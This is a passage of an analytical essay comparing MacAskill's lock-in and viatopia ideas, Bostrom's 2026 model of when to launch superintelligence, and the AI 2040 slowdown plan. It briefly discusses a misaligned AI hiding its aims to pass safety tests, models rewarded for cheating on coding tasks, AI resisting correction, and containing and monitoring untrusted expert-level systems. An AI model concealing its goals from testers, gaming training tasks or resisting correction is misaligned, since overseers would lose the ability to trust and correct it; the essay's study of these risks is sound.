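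Even a moderate chance of lock-in can affect the order, though. In the earlier worked example, putting flourishing first was better if the chance of lock-in exceeded about 45%, assuming that a future with unshaped values was half as good as a well-chosen one. Using MacAskill's figure of 10% instead of half lowers the threshold to about 25%. However, the example assumes that five years of work on flourishing would certainly succeed, which nobody can guarantee.

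### Which decisions can wait?

Lock-in gives planners a reason to settle some matters early and to keep others open. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill makes proposals of both kinds. He presents them as first ideas and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful.

People know too little at present to decide what rights AI systems should have or how to use the resources of space. One proposal would leave the final answers until later, but these questions won't stay open by themselves. Companies that own AI systems will get used to the profits and may train the systems not to ask for rights. Space could go to whoever seizes it first, and large-scale settlement may start only a few years after leaders begin to take it seriously. Postponing these decisions therefore requires some rules now. For example, new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system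 conditional on international agreement, and laws on AI rights could expire after 20 years unless legislators renewed them.

MacAskill's precedent for temporary rules is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. A project to build AGI could start the same way, although its members would have to make sure that the AGI didn't give one of them the power to ignore the renewal date.

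Some decisions can't wait. A developer who aligns a superintelligence has to specify whom it obeys, and that person or group may end up with something close to a world government. Rules against using AI to stage a coup have to be in place before anyone has an AI capable of it. The character of AI systems also matters early, because leaders will rely on their advice during the transition. If humans lose control anyway, the values of those systems will determine what happens next. Methods of collective decision-making are a less obvious case, but they are hard to reform later because any change takes power from people who already have it.

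Acting early on values can make AI less safe. An AI with firm moral views of its own may be less willing to let people correct it, and giving AI systems too many rights too soon could make it easier for them to take control. MacAskill acknowledges both conflicts but would still work to keep AI correctable and under human control, partly because this gives people more time to work on values.

MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include slowing AI down. Most of the lock-in mechanisms depend on AGI or on the rapid growth that might follow it, so the halts that ControlAI and MIRI want would postpone both the danger of extinction and many of the deadlines for avoiding lock-in. However, the bodies that enforced a halt might become hard to remove. MacAskill's argument is a stronger objection to plans in which developers build AGI during the safety stage, because someone would then have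 to decide who controls it long before the flourishing stage began.

### The defence of putting survival first

MacAskill gives two replies to the argument that extinction is certain to be permanent, while people might eventually overturn a bad constitution. First, he thinks that if humanity died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space. If these replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems. Second, an AI that took over would probably build a civilisation too. Anyone who considers that outcome bad is already judging the quality of a distant future, which sceptics about flourishing say people can't do.

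The second reply is more convincing than the first, which depends on guesses about evolution and aliens. Neither reply affects the most ordinary reason for preventing extinction, which is that it would kill everyone alive. MacAskill deliberately leaves such obligations out of his comparison and accepts that they generally favour work on survival.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised a related objection to Bostrom's calculation that even a tiny cut in existential risk was worth a delay of millions of years. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, a post first published in 2013, Beckstead (2023) accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. But he denied that this was strong evidence for prioritising existential risk, because many other actions might affect that potential too. In MacAskill's model, a reform that made every later century 1% better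 for as long as humanity lasted would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. Bostrom's large numbers apply equally to both, so the choice between them depends on which is easier to achieve and more likely to last.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, develop this into a case against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. They reject the assumption that nearly every likely future is either extremely good or close to worthless, which they say would justify focusing exclusively on existential risk. In *Against Maxipok*, a Forethought summary, they add that people can influence whether and when values and institutions become locked in, and which ones do.

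A defender of Bostrom's rule can answer that a lock-in forfeiting 90% of the future's value is itself an existential catastrophe, since it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it greatly expands the safety stage. Planners would have to prevent bad constitutions and bad distributions of power as well as extinction, so they would need some view of which ones were bad. The answer also doesn't cover smaller losses, such as an early allocation of space that wasted a third of it.

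Another defence is that later people will know more. They may have had centuries of debate and help from superintelligent advisers, so people today would be foolish to choose their values for them. MacAskill agrees that nobody should commit to a detailed ideal now. But later people can use their knowledge only if they still have the power to act on it and want to. A dictator's subjects might understand ethics far better than we do and be unable to change anything. The argument therefore supports postponing the choice of a final goal and, equally, acting early to stop anyone from making that choice for everyone.

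The most serious difficulty is tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort would achieve. MacAskill himself says that if the argument fails, this is why. One reader of his introductory post claimed that promoting flourishing is more robustly good than promoting survival, because a surviving civilisation might turn out badly. Ben West replied that this advantage tends to disappear in practice. For example, giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm, but they could then outnumber humans and take power from them. Preventing extinction seemed to West one of the most reliable things anyone could do. MacAskill agreed with the reader's main point but conceded that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be far from robust.

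In a rough calculation with a ratio of 36, work on flourishing breaks even if a given effort solves one thirty-sixth as large a share of the flourishing problem as it would of the survival problem. If a flourishing project has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if it were sure to help, so the advantage falls from 36 to 3.6. At a 51% chance of helping, the advantage disappears. Whether a project helps or harms therefore matters at least as much as the size of the problem, and for many of the proposals nobody yet knows which it would do.

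People also disagree more about values than about survival. A sample question from the host of the online debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was whether any work on the value of the future has as much moral support as reducing extinction risk. Measures against coups may come closest, since people with very different ideals can all fear a dictator. A proposal to give AI systems the vote would have far less support, and an international agreement that included it might lose members who would have signed one about safety alone.

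### Viatopia

MacAskill wants people to prepare for a very good future without having to say what it is. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state in which society is well placed to find its way to a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares this to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to see more.

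He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations have found most such designs repellent. Others, whom he calls protopians, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that approach would not be enough during a transition to superintelligence, when leaders would face many huge problems at once and need some way to rank them. A rule to fix whatever was most urgent would give a government little help in choosing between faster cures and a slower, safer transition.

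His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that are useful whatever people want, such as material abundance, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. For people to choose well, he adds, a wide range of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

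This scheme keeps most of the staged order, since the pursuit of any detailed ideal still comes last, after safety and stability. The main change is that an open distribution of power and good methods of debate now come early too, alongside safety and stability. A Narrow Path leaves the problem of concentrated power largely to democratic deliberation after Phase 2, whereas MacAskill would treat it as urgent from the start.

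The long reflection is one possible viatopia. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Forethought's newsletter version of the essay, MacAskill says the reflection might not need to last very long with the help of superintelligence.

The newsletter also defines a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In the survival and flourishing model, each quantity must then be at least 50%, so a society that neglects either one doesn't qualify. At 80% survival, flourishing would have to reach 62.5%. MacAskill's illustrative figures give a total of only 8%, far below the threshold. The definition is of little use as an exit condition because it depends on what a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would believe, and governments have no access to such an observer.

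Like Ord, MacAskill wants institutions that last but don't close off later choices. A constitution that protects free debate from every future majority is itself a form of lock-in, but adding an expiry date would give an ambitious leader a regular opportunity to abolish it.

A reader of the newsletter doubted that there is any "we" who could steer towards viatopia, since people who could agree on a direction would have done so already. Viatopia requires less agreement than the reader suggests, because governments with opposite ideals can both want to avoid war and keep their own options open. But a government that expects to reach superintelligence first, whose cooperation would matter most, has less reason to keep everyone else's options open.

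## Nick Bostrom's 2026 model: build quickly, then pause before launch

MacAskill's argument depends on the value of a very long future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead judges the launch of superintelligence only by the interests of people alive now. On this person-affecting view, he finds that the best course is often to build AGI quickly, pause for months or a few years, and then launch it even if a substantial risk of extinction remains. In *Astronomical Waste*, an impersonal view led him to put safety far ahead of speed. He leaves that view for later work, which he admitted he might never do when he posted the 2026 paper online.

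Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could cure diseases and reverse ageing might save most of them, so delay also leads to deaths.

### Launch now or never

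Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

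The threshold is so high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would also fall if the treatments reached only some of the survivors. If one in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%.

None of this shows that launching now is better than launching in ten years, because the calculation only compares launching now with never launching. It also counts death as the worst outcome, so it leaves out the possibility that survivors would live in lasting misery.

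One reader pointed out that an average lifespan doesn't show who dies. A 96% chance that everyone dies gives the same average as killing 96% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, and almost everyone would find the second option appalling. Bostrom replied that he meant only to show that a launch would raise life expectancy under his assumptions, not to call such a risk "acceptable". He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from letting a technology develop.

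### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let *m0* be the yearly death rate before launch and *m1* the rate after a successful launch. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p0* and falls at a continuous rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *p* = *p0* × e^(−*kt*). If the launch takes place at that point, the average person's remaining life expectancy is

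(1 − e^(−*m0t*))/*m0* + e^(−*m0t*) × (1 − *p*)/*m1*.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the many years of life that follow.

A little more waiting increases this total as long as *kp*/*m1* + 1 is greater than *m0*(1 − *p*)/*m1*. On the left are the gain from a safer launch and the extra year lived while waiting. On the right is the loss from people dying before they can benefit. The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to

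(*m0* − *m1*)/(*k* + *m0*).

The formula in Bostrom's appendix for the best launch date gives the same threshold.

Suppose *m0* is 1/40, *m1* is 1/1,400, *k* is 0.1 and the starting risk is 50%. At first, a year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years of life expectancy, while deaths before the launch subtract only 17.5, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The gain and the loss balance at about 28 years each when the risk reaches 19%, after about 9.5 years. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, although about 21% of the people alive at the start would have died before the launch.

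The table shows how the pace of safety work changes the result, still starting from a 50% risk.

| Rate at which risk falls (*k*) | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.4 years |

The wait is longest when safety work proceeds at an intermediate rate, around 0.08. If the work is very slow, each year of waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths in that year, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that more waiting gains little. People would launch early in both cases, but at very different levels of risk. At a rate of 0.01 they would accept a 50% chance of extinction because they have little hope of reducing it, while at a rate of 3 they would accept less than 1%.

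These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. A constant death rate of one in 40 matches the average remaining lifespan, but it exaggerates how soon people die. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Real death rates start low and rise as people age. The threshold formula still works if *m0* is the death rate at the moment of decision. If that rate were 1%, the threshold would be about 8%, and a planner who started at 50% would wait almost 18 years. Bostrom uses the same rate of one in 40 in most of his later models, so their pauses are probably too short as well.

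He then refines the model by adding a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the further away it is, and a better quality of life after launch. He also allows for caution, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

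| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Also, extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years |

A higher discount rate can favour launching later or sooner. If a launch only makes lives longer, a higher rate favours waiting because most of the extra years are far away. If it also makes life much better, a higher rate can favour an earlier launch because impatient people want the better life sooner.

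In the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years without discounting, the allowance for caution would lower the tolerable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom takes it from studies of how people value extra years of life, but those studies don't measure how people feel about a gamble that could kill everyone they know. In the last row of the table, the launch still has about a 21% chance of causing human extinction.

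### Why pause just before launch?

So far, safety has improved at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. They can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall".

He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they do. Phase 2 has four parts, and the figures below come from his examples.

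| Part | Length | Yearly fall in risk | What researchers are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | Making the first tests and changes on the real system |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | Continuing this work after solving the easiest problems |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | Working at about the pace of Phase 1 |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Doing basic research or designing new kinds of AI |

If a system had a 50% risk at the start of Phase 2, the risk would fall to 35% after 2a and 26% after 2b. Five more years at the slower rate of 2c would lower it only to about 20%. Most of the benefit of a pause therefore comes in its first 16 months.

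The best pause depends on when AGI arrives and how dangerous it would be to launch it today. In these examples, the risk falls by 10% a year both before AGI arrives and during phase 2c.

| AGI available | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| In 10 years | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |
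| In 20 years | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when 2a, 2b and 2c end. The short pauses therefore depend heavily on how long Bostrom assumes rapid progress will last. He gives reasons to expect a windfall but doesn't measure one. If 2c brought a 5% yearly improvement instead of 10%, the 4.1-year pause in the first row would shrink to 1.3 years.

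Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up Phase 1. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best course in his model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 4.1 years and launch 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The strategy is riskier than its slogan suggests. If AGI arrived on schedule, the best pause would be 1.3 years and the risk at launch would be about 15%. Hurrying would bring the launch forward by a little over two years but raise the risk to nearly 20%. Someone who cared only about people alive now might accept this, but anyone who also cared about future generations would have strong reason to reject it.

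The windfall is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a design. But MIRI's researchers doubt that early AGIs could help enough with alignment, and the dangerous system would already exist during the pause. If safety work went no faster after AGI arrived than before, rushing through Phase 1 would not improve safety, and it would be better to have the extra time before anyone had built the dangerous system. The AI Futures Project also wants to pause around this point, when AI reaches the level of human experts, but for years.

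### Letting tests decide the launch

In the models above, people know how dangerous the system is, but Bostrom also considers a planner who has to find out through testing. When AGI arrives, its risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but the most dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly.

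The first test would take place about ten weeks into the pause, when the average risk across the seven possibilities would have fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower the planner's estimate to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%. The planner launches after enough good results and keeps working after bad ones, so the pause has no fixed length.

In two of Bostrom's examples, testing leaves the planner better off, though it delays the launch in one and brings it forward in the other. In the first, AGI is five years away, and testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In the second, AGI is available now, and testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

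This exit condition is better than a date because it responds to evidence. Bostrom notes that it works only if the people in charge base their decision on the results. It also requires dangerous systems to fail the tests more often than safe ones. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims, and points to growing evidence that current AI systems are starting to develop the situational awareness this would require. If the most dangerous systems passed as often as the safest, a pass would leave the estimate at 40%, and a series of passes would only create false confidence.

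### When a pause does harm

Bostrom doesn't treat his results as a policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. In the second half of the paper, he describes ways a pause could make matters worse. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause and keep that system afterward.

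A pause can also become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if the pause results from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

Bostrom most favours a pause by the leading developer, which could use some or all of its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months. That might cover 2a, which has 3.6 months of very fast progress, but probably not the full year of 2b, so one company acting alone could not carry out many of the pauses in his tables.

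A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and abuse of power. A well-verified international ban would leave less room for secret military work. It would also be the hardest to end, because AI development could not continue anywhere else, and the body enforcing it might move towards global totalitarianism.

For a close race between the United States and China, Bostrom suggests that both sides suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. ControlAI and MIRI also want inspections, but they would start much earlier and continue for decades. In Bostrom's model, most of that time would fall in Phase 1, when safety work is slower. The two groups answer that governments may be unable to stop anything by the time Phase 2 begins. The model can't be used to settle this,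 because it assumes that whoever has AGI is free to pause.

Background dangers could rise at the same time. Systems close to AGI might help someone design a biological weapon or set off a major war. If the death rate doubled when Phase 2 began, the 4.1-year pause in the earlier table would shrink to 1.3 years.

### Who may take the risk?

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 0.1, someone with five years left would gain from an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left would do better to wait about 13 years.

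Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposite view, that a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, which would favour the young and a much later launch. He argues that old age is unattractive today mostly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in return for excellent health.

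Häggström objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a complete ban. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. If people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would reject the question rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

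A reader of the online version similarly objected that the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision but could still use an analysis of the risks. He thinks such an analysis is also useful for AI, whoever ought to decide.

This is a better answer to the reader than to Häggström. A surgeon needs only one patient's permission, but a launch would risk the lives of billions of people who had refused, including young people who would gain from waiting. An analyst can study the best launch date without settling who should choose it, but a developer would have to settle that before using the analysis to justify a launch.

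Häggström is even more troubled by Bostrom's omission of future generations. He accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to use a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He fears that readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, and that Bostrom can then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom has said that he would not call the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and that philosophers can make progress by studying the parts one at a time. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper in the misleading way his critics fear. In reply to another reader, he argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but a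 government can give future people much less weight than current citizens and still care a great deal whether humanity survives.

The case for an early launch depends heavily on leaving out future people, and even modest concern for them lengthens the best wait. Suppose people value the survival of later generations as much as their own possible 1,400 years, and the risk falls from 50% at a rate of 0.1 as before. The best wait rises from 9.5 years to about 17.5, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 9%. If they value it ten times as much, they would wait about 41 years and launch with a risk below 1%. These figures exclude other threats to humanity during the wait and assume that safety work never slows down.

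### Could medicine save people without superintelligence?

Another reader complained that Bostrom makes almost no allowance for medical progress from narrow AI or ordinary research, which might produce treatments within a 30-year-old's lifetime. Bostrom includes lower death rates as a variation on his main model, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

If medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the simple threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%, but the best wait in the example with a 50% starting risk would rise from 9.5 years to nearly 16. If medicine alone achieved everything superintelligence could, *m0* would equal *m1* and the threshold would be zero. People who cared only about living longer would then wait for as long as the risk kept falling.

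Bostrom agrees that slower ageing would favour a longer wait. He writes that if a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years became likely, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. About as many people would die during that wait as would die in less than ten years at today's death rates. In his model with phases, a medical breakthrough at the start of Phase 2 lengthens the pause less. If AGI is available now, the pause grows from 4.1 to 6.3 years for a 50% risk, and from 6.3 to 14.5 years for a 95% risk.

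Other readers asked about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer. But hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics, and research on ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

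His doubts about quick breakthroughs are reasonable, since new treatments need years of trials and must then reach billions of people, but he should still have estimated their probability. Even a moderate chance of much better medicine within 20 years would matter for younger people, who make up a large part of the population he is trying to serve.

### Could the waiting go on forever?

One reader suspected that the model would always lead to another delay. If it gives a three-year wait today and people run it again next year for whoever is alive then, it might give three years again.

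The basic model doesn't have this problem, because its threshold depends on the death rates and the pace of safety work, not on the date. In the example, the threshold stays at 19% while the risk falls towards it. After one year, the risk is about 45% and the remaining wait is about 8.5 years, one year less than before. This remains true if the second calculation includes people born in the meantime, as long as the average death rate is still one in 40.

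The wait can get longer if the facts change. If researchers found after five years that the risk was still 50%, the full 9.5-year wait would start again. Better medicine would also lower the threshold. These would be good reasons for a longer delay, because the original estimate would have been wrong.

Bostrom describes less rational causes of delay in a footnote. Leaders could firmly intend to launch but balk each time the moment comes, like a swimmer about to enter cold water. The decision might also keep passing to people who are young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A rule setting the acceptable risk in advance would make repeated postponement harder to justify, although officials who wanted more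 time could still raise their estimate of the risk.

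## AI 2040: a slowdown with a long stop at human-expert level

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a stop of roughly five years, longer than Bostrom usually favours, after several years of deliberately slow progress. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call their proposal Plan A because they recommend it. They don't predict that it will happen, but they think it is plausible enough to aim for.

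Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the story but isn't one of its listed authors, explains its rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government makes only good choices, while other countries act in their own interest, even if that means working against the United States. The story therefore isn't meant to be realistic about how wise presidents are, but China's decisions and the technical claims have to be believable.

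Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, compared Plan A with four alternatives in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Plan D, American companies race ahead as fast as they can. In Plan C, they slow down for safety, but only by the few months they can spare without losing their lead over China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects to protect that lead. Plan S, for "shut it all down", is a deal with China to stop creating new AI systems. Kokotajlo thinks B, C and D leave far too little time to solve alignment. He also fears a race would end with one to three companies, or one government, in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

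### From a deal with China to superintelligence

| Date | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | AI dominates the American election, and the new president offers China a deal |
| 2030 | Both countries have the means to monitor each other's data centres |
| Early 2030s | They allow more capable AI in small steps, at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | They stop at the level of top human experts, and the resulting systems work on alignment |
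| Around 2040 | People give aligned AI the final say over a few state powers, and superintelligence follows |

The deal begins with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the two countries or in places that depend heavily on one of them, such as Taiwan. Inspectors from both sides would make sure that new chips go only to licensed data centres. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to sites that the other side can inspect. According to Alexander, AI 2040 estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would still regulate its own companies, so the plan needs no global regulator.

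The two governments then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling, but they have to publish their methods and what happens in their research data centres. The finished models and customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to speed up safety research and make it harder for a chief executive to give a model secret loyalties. It should also let companies in other countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly.

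A slowdown could backfire if the deal collapsed. By then, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and a new race would go much faster than the original one. AI 2040 therefore proposes making any data centre built after the deal easy to destroy. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's new sites without attacking its territory. AI 2040 also recommends that progress come mostly from more compute and as little as possible from better algorithms, because researchers would still know the algorithms after the data centres were destroyed.

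In the mid-2030s, the plan stops raising the ceiling on AI capabilities when AI is as good as a top human expert at nearly every job. These systems may still be misaligned, so this stage relies on containing and monitoring them. Alexander accepts that the same precautions would fail against a superintelligence, which is the main reason the plan stops at human-expert level.

During the stop, researchers first try to produce systems that are honest in every situation tested, though without a guarantee for new ones. Kokotajlo points out that companies now train models on some programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, which rewards cheating. Companies in a race have little time to find and fix these tasks, but during a stop they could. Once the systems are honest enough to trust with real research, huge numbers of them look for methods with stronger guarantees. They might even design new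 kinds of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest expert-level systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. MIRI's researchers doubt this, and under their draft agreement no one would build such systems.

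### Large benefits before alignment is solved

ControlAI would keep general, autonomous AI out of the economy until scientists could show in advance what it would do. In Plan A, such systems do most of the world's work for years while their alignment is still in doubt. Safety comes first only in the sense that people can contain the systems they have. The material benefits come next, followed by the methods that would make superintelligence safe.

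The benefits are large because AI workers multiply much faster than people. Factories might double the number of AI systems and robots once or twice a year. Suppose AI workers start at 1% of the human workforce and double every year. Their growth in the first year increases the total workforce by only about 1%. After seven years, they outnumber human workers, and the next doubling increases the total by 56%.

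The figures below are the authors' assumptions and the results of their own economic model. Alexander says the dividend amounts are adjusted for a steep fall in prices.

| Measure | Figure in the story |
|---|---|
| Economic growth in 2032–33 | About 85% |
| Limit on growth that governments agree on | About one doubling a year |
| Yearly dividend for each citizen in 2033 | $25,000 |
| Yearly dividend in 2035 | $1.6 million |
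| Americans with jobs in 2036–37 | 8% |
| World output over the 2030s | Up about 200 times |

Growing 200-fold in ten years requires average growth of about 70% a year. The dividend rises even faster, 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold. The dividend's share of national income would have to rise about sixteenfold to make up the difference, unless the adjustment for falling prices explains some of it. The $1.6 million is therefore best read as an indication of the scale AI 2040 envisions.

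Even the growth rates may be too high. A reader with industrial experience, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, warned that researchers underestimate physical tasks. Folding sheet metal sounds simple but is very hard for a machine to learn, and new factories also need permits and raw materials. Zvi agrees in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the growth estimates are probably optimistic, but he doesn't think slower growth would change the recommendations much. Slower growth would still weaken one argument for the order, which is that early benefits give voters and governments a reason to keep the deal.

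Early benefits also weaken Bostrom's argument for haste, because in his model better medicine justifies a longer wait. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035 in Plan A, five years before superintelligence. If expert-level AI can produce these cures, people alive now lose much less from the stop.

Citizens may still lose power, however. Kokotajlo himself argues that they have influence partly because governments need their work and military service. With 8% of Americans in jobs, the dividend would replace lost wages but not that influence. One reader asked what would happen if the government decided to spend the money on something else. AI 2040 expresses hope that widely available AI advisers would help voters hold leaders to account, but by then voters would have little economic power.

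Growth also creates a problem between countries. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. In the story, governments confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. They also limit the number of chips and robots, and share permit revenue with their citizens.

### What ends the stop?

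The stop has no fixed end date. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the expert-level systems are fully aligned, they give AI the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents still run daily policy, but if one tries to stage a coup or launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses.

The test for superintelligence is stricter and requires an alignment plan that provably works for it. In the story, people have such a plan soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the narrative. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long. The stop at expert level may continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

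These tests would be difficult to apply. AI 2040 expects the deal to be fragile, so leaders who still had doubts in 2045 would be under pressure to declare the problem solved. Most of the evidence would come from research by the AI systems being tested. Other AI systems and human experts could check it, but people might not be able to follow all of it.

The handover is also a form of lock-in, much like MacAskill's AGI-enforced constitution. It is meant to prevent coups and wars, but a mistake in the AI's instructions would be very hard to correct once the AI controlled the weapons. According to Zvi, the authors would prefer a slower handover than the one in their story.

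### Why not wait longer?

Alexander's main reason for not waiting is that the deal may collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

The middle column below assumes, for illustration, that a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The last column uses an estimate from a contributor to the plan's modelling, who put the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by 2040 at about 50% in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Over ten years, that is equivalent to about 6.7% a year.

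| Years since the deal began | Chance it still holds at 5% a year | At 6.7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 25 | 28% | 18% |
| 50 | 8% | 3% |

Suppose researchers need ten years to solve alignment with help from expert-level AI and 50 years without it. If the deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. The help would then be worth having even if the expert-level systems were themselves quite dangerous.

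Both columns assume the yearly risk stays the same. If it started at 5% and fell by a tenth every year as the two countries got used to the deal, the deal would have about a 60% chance of lasting forever. One reader of the announcement expects relations between the great powers to improve, as they did between France and Germany over the past century. If that is right, waiting is much less risky than the authors think.

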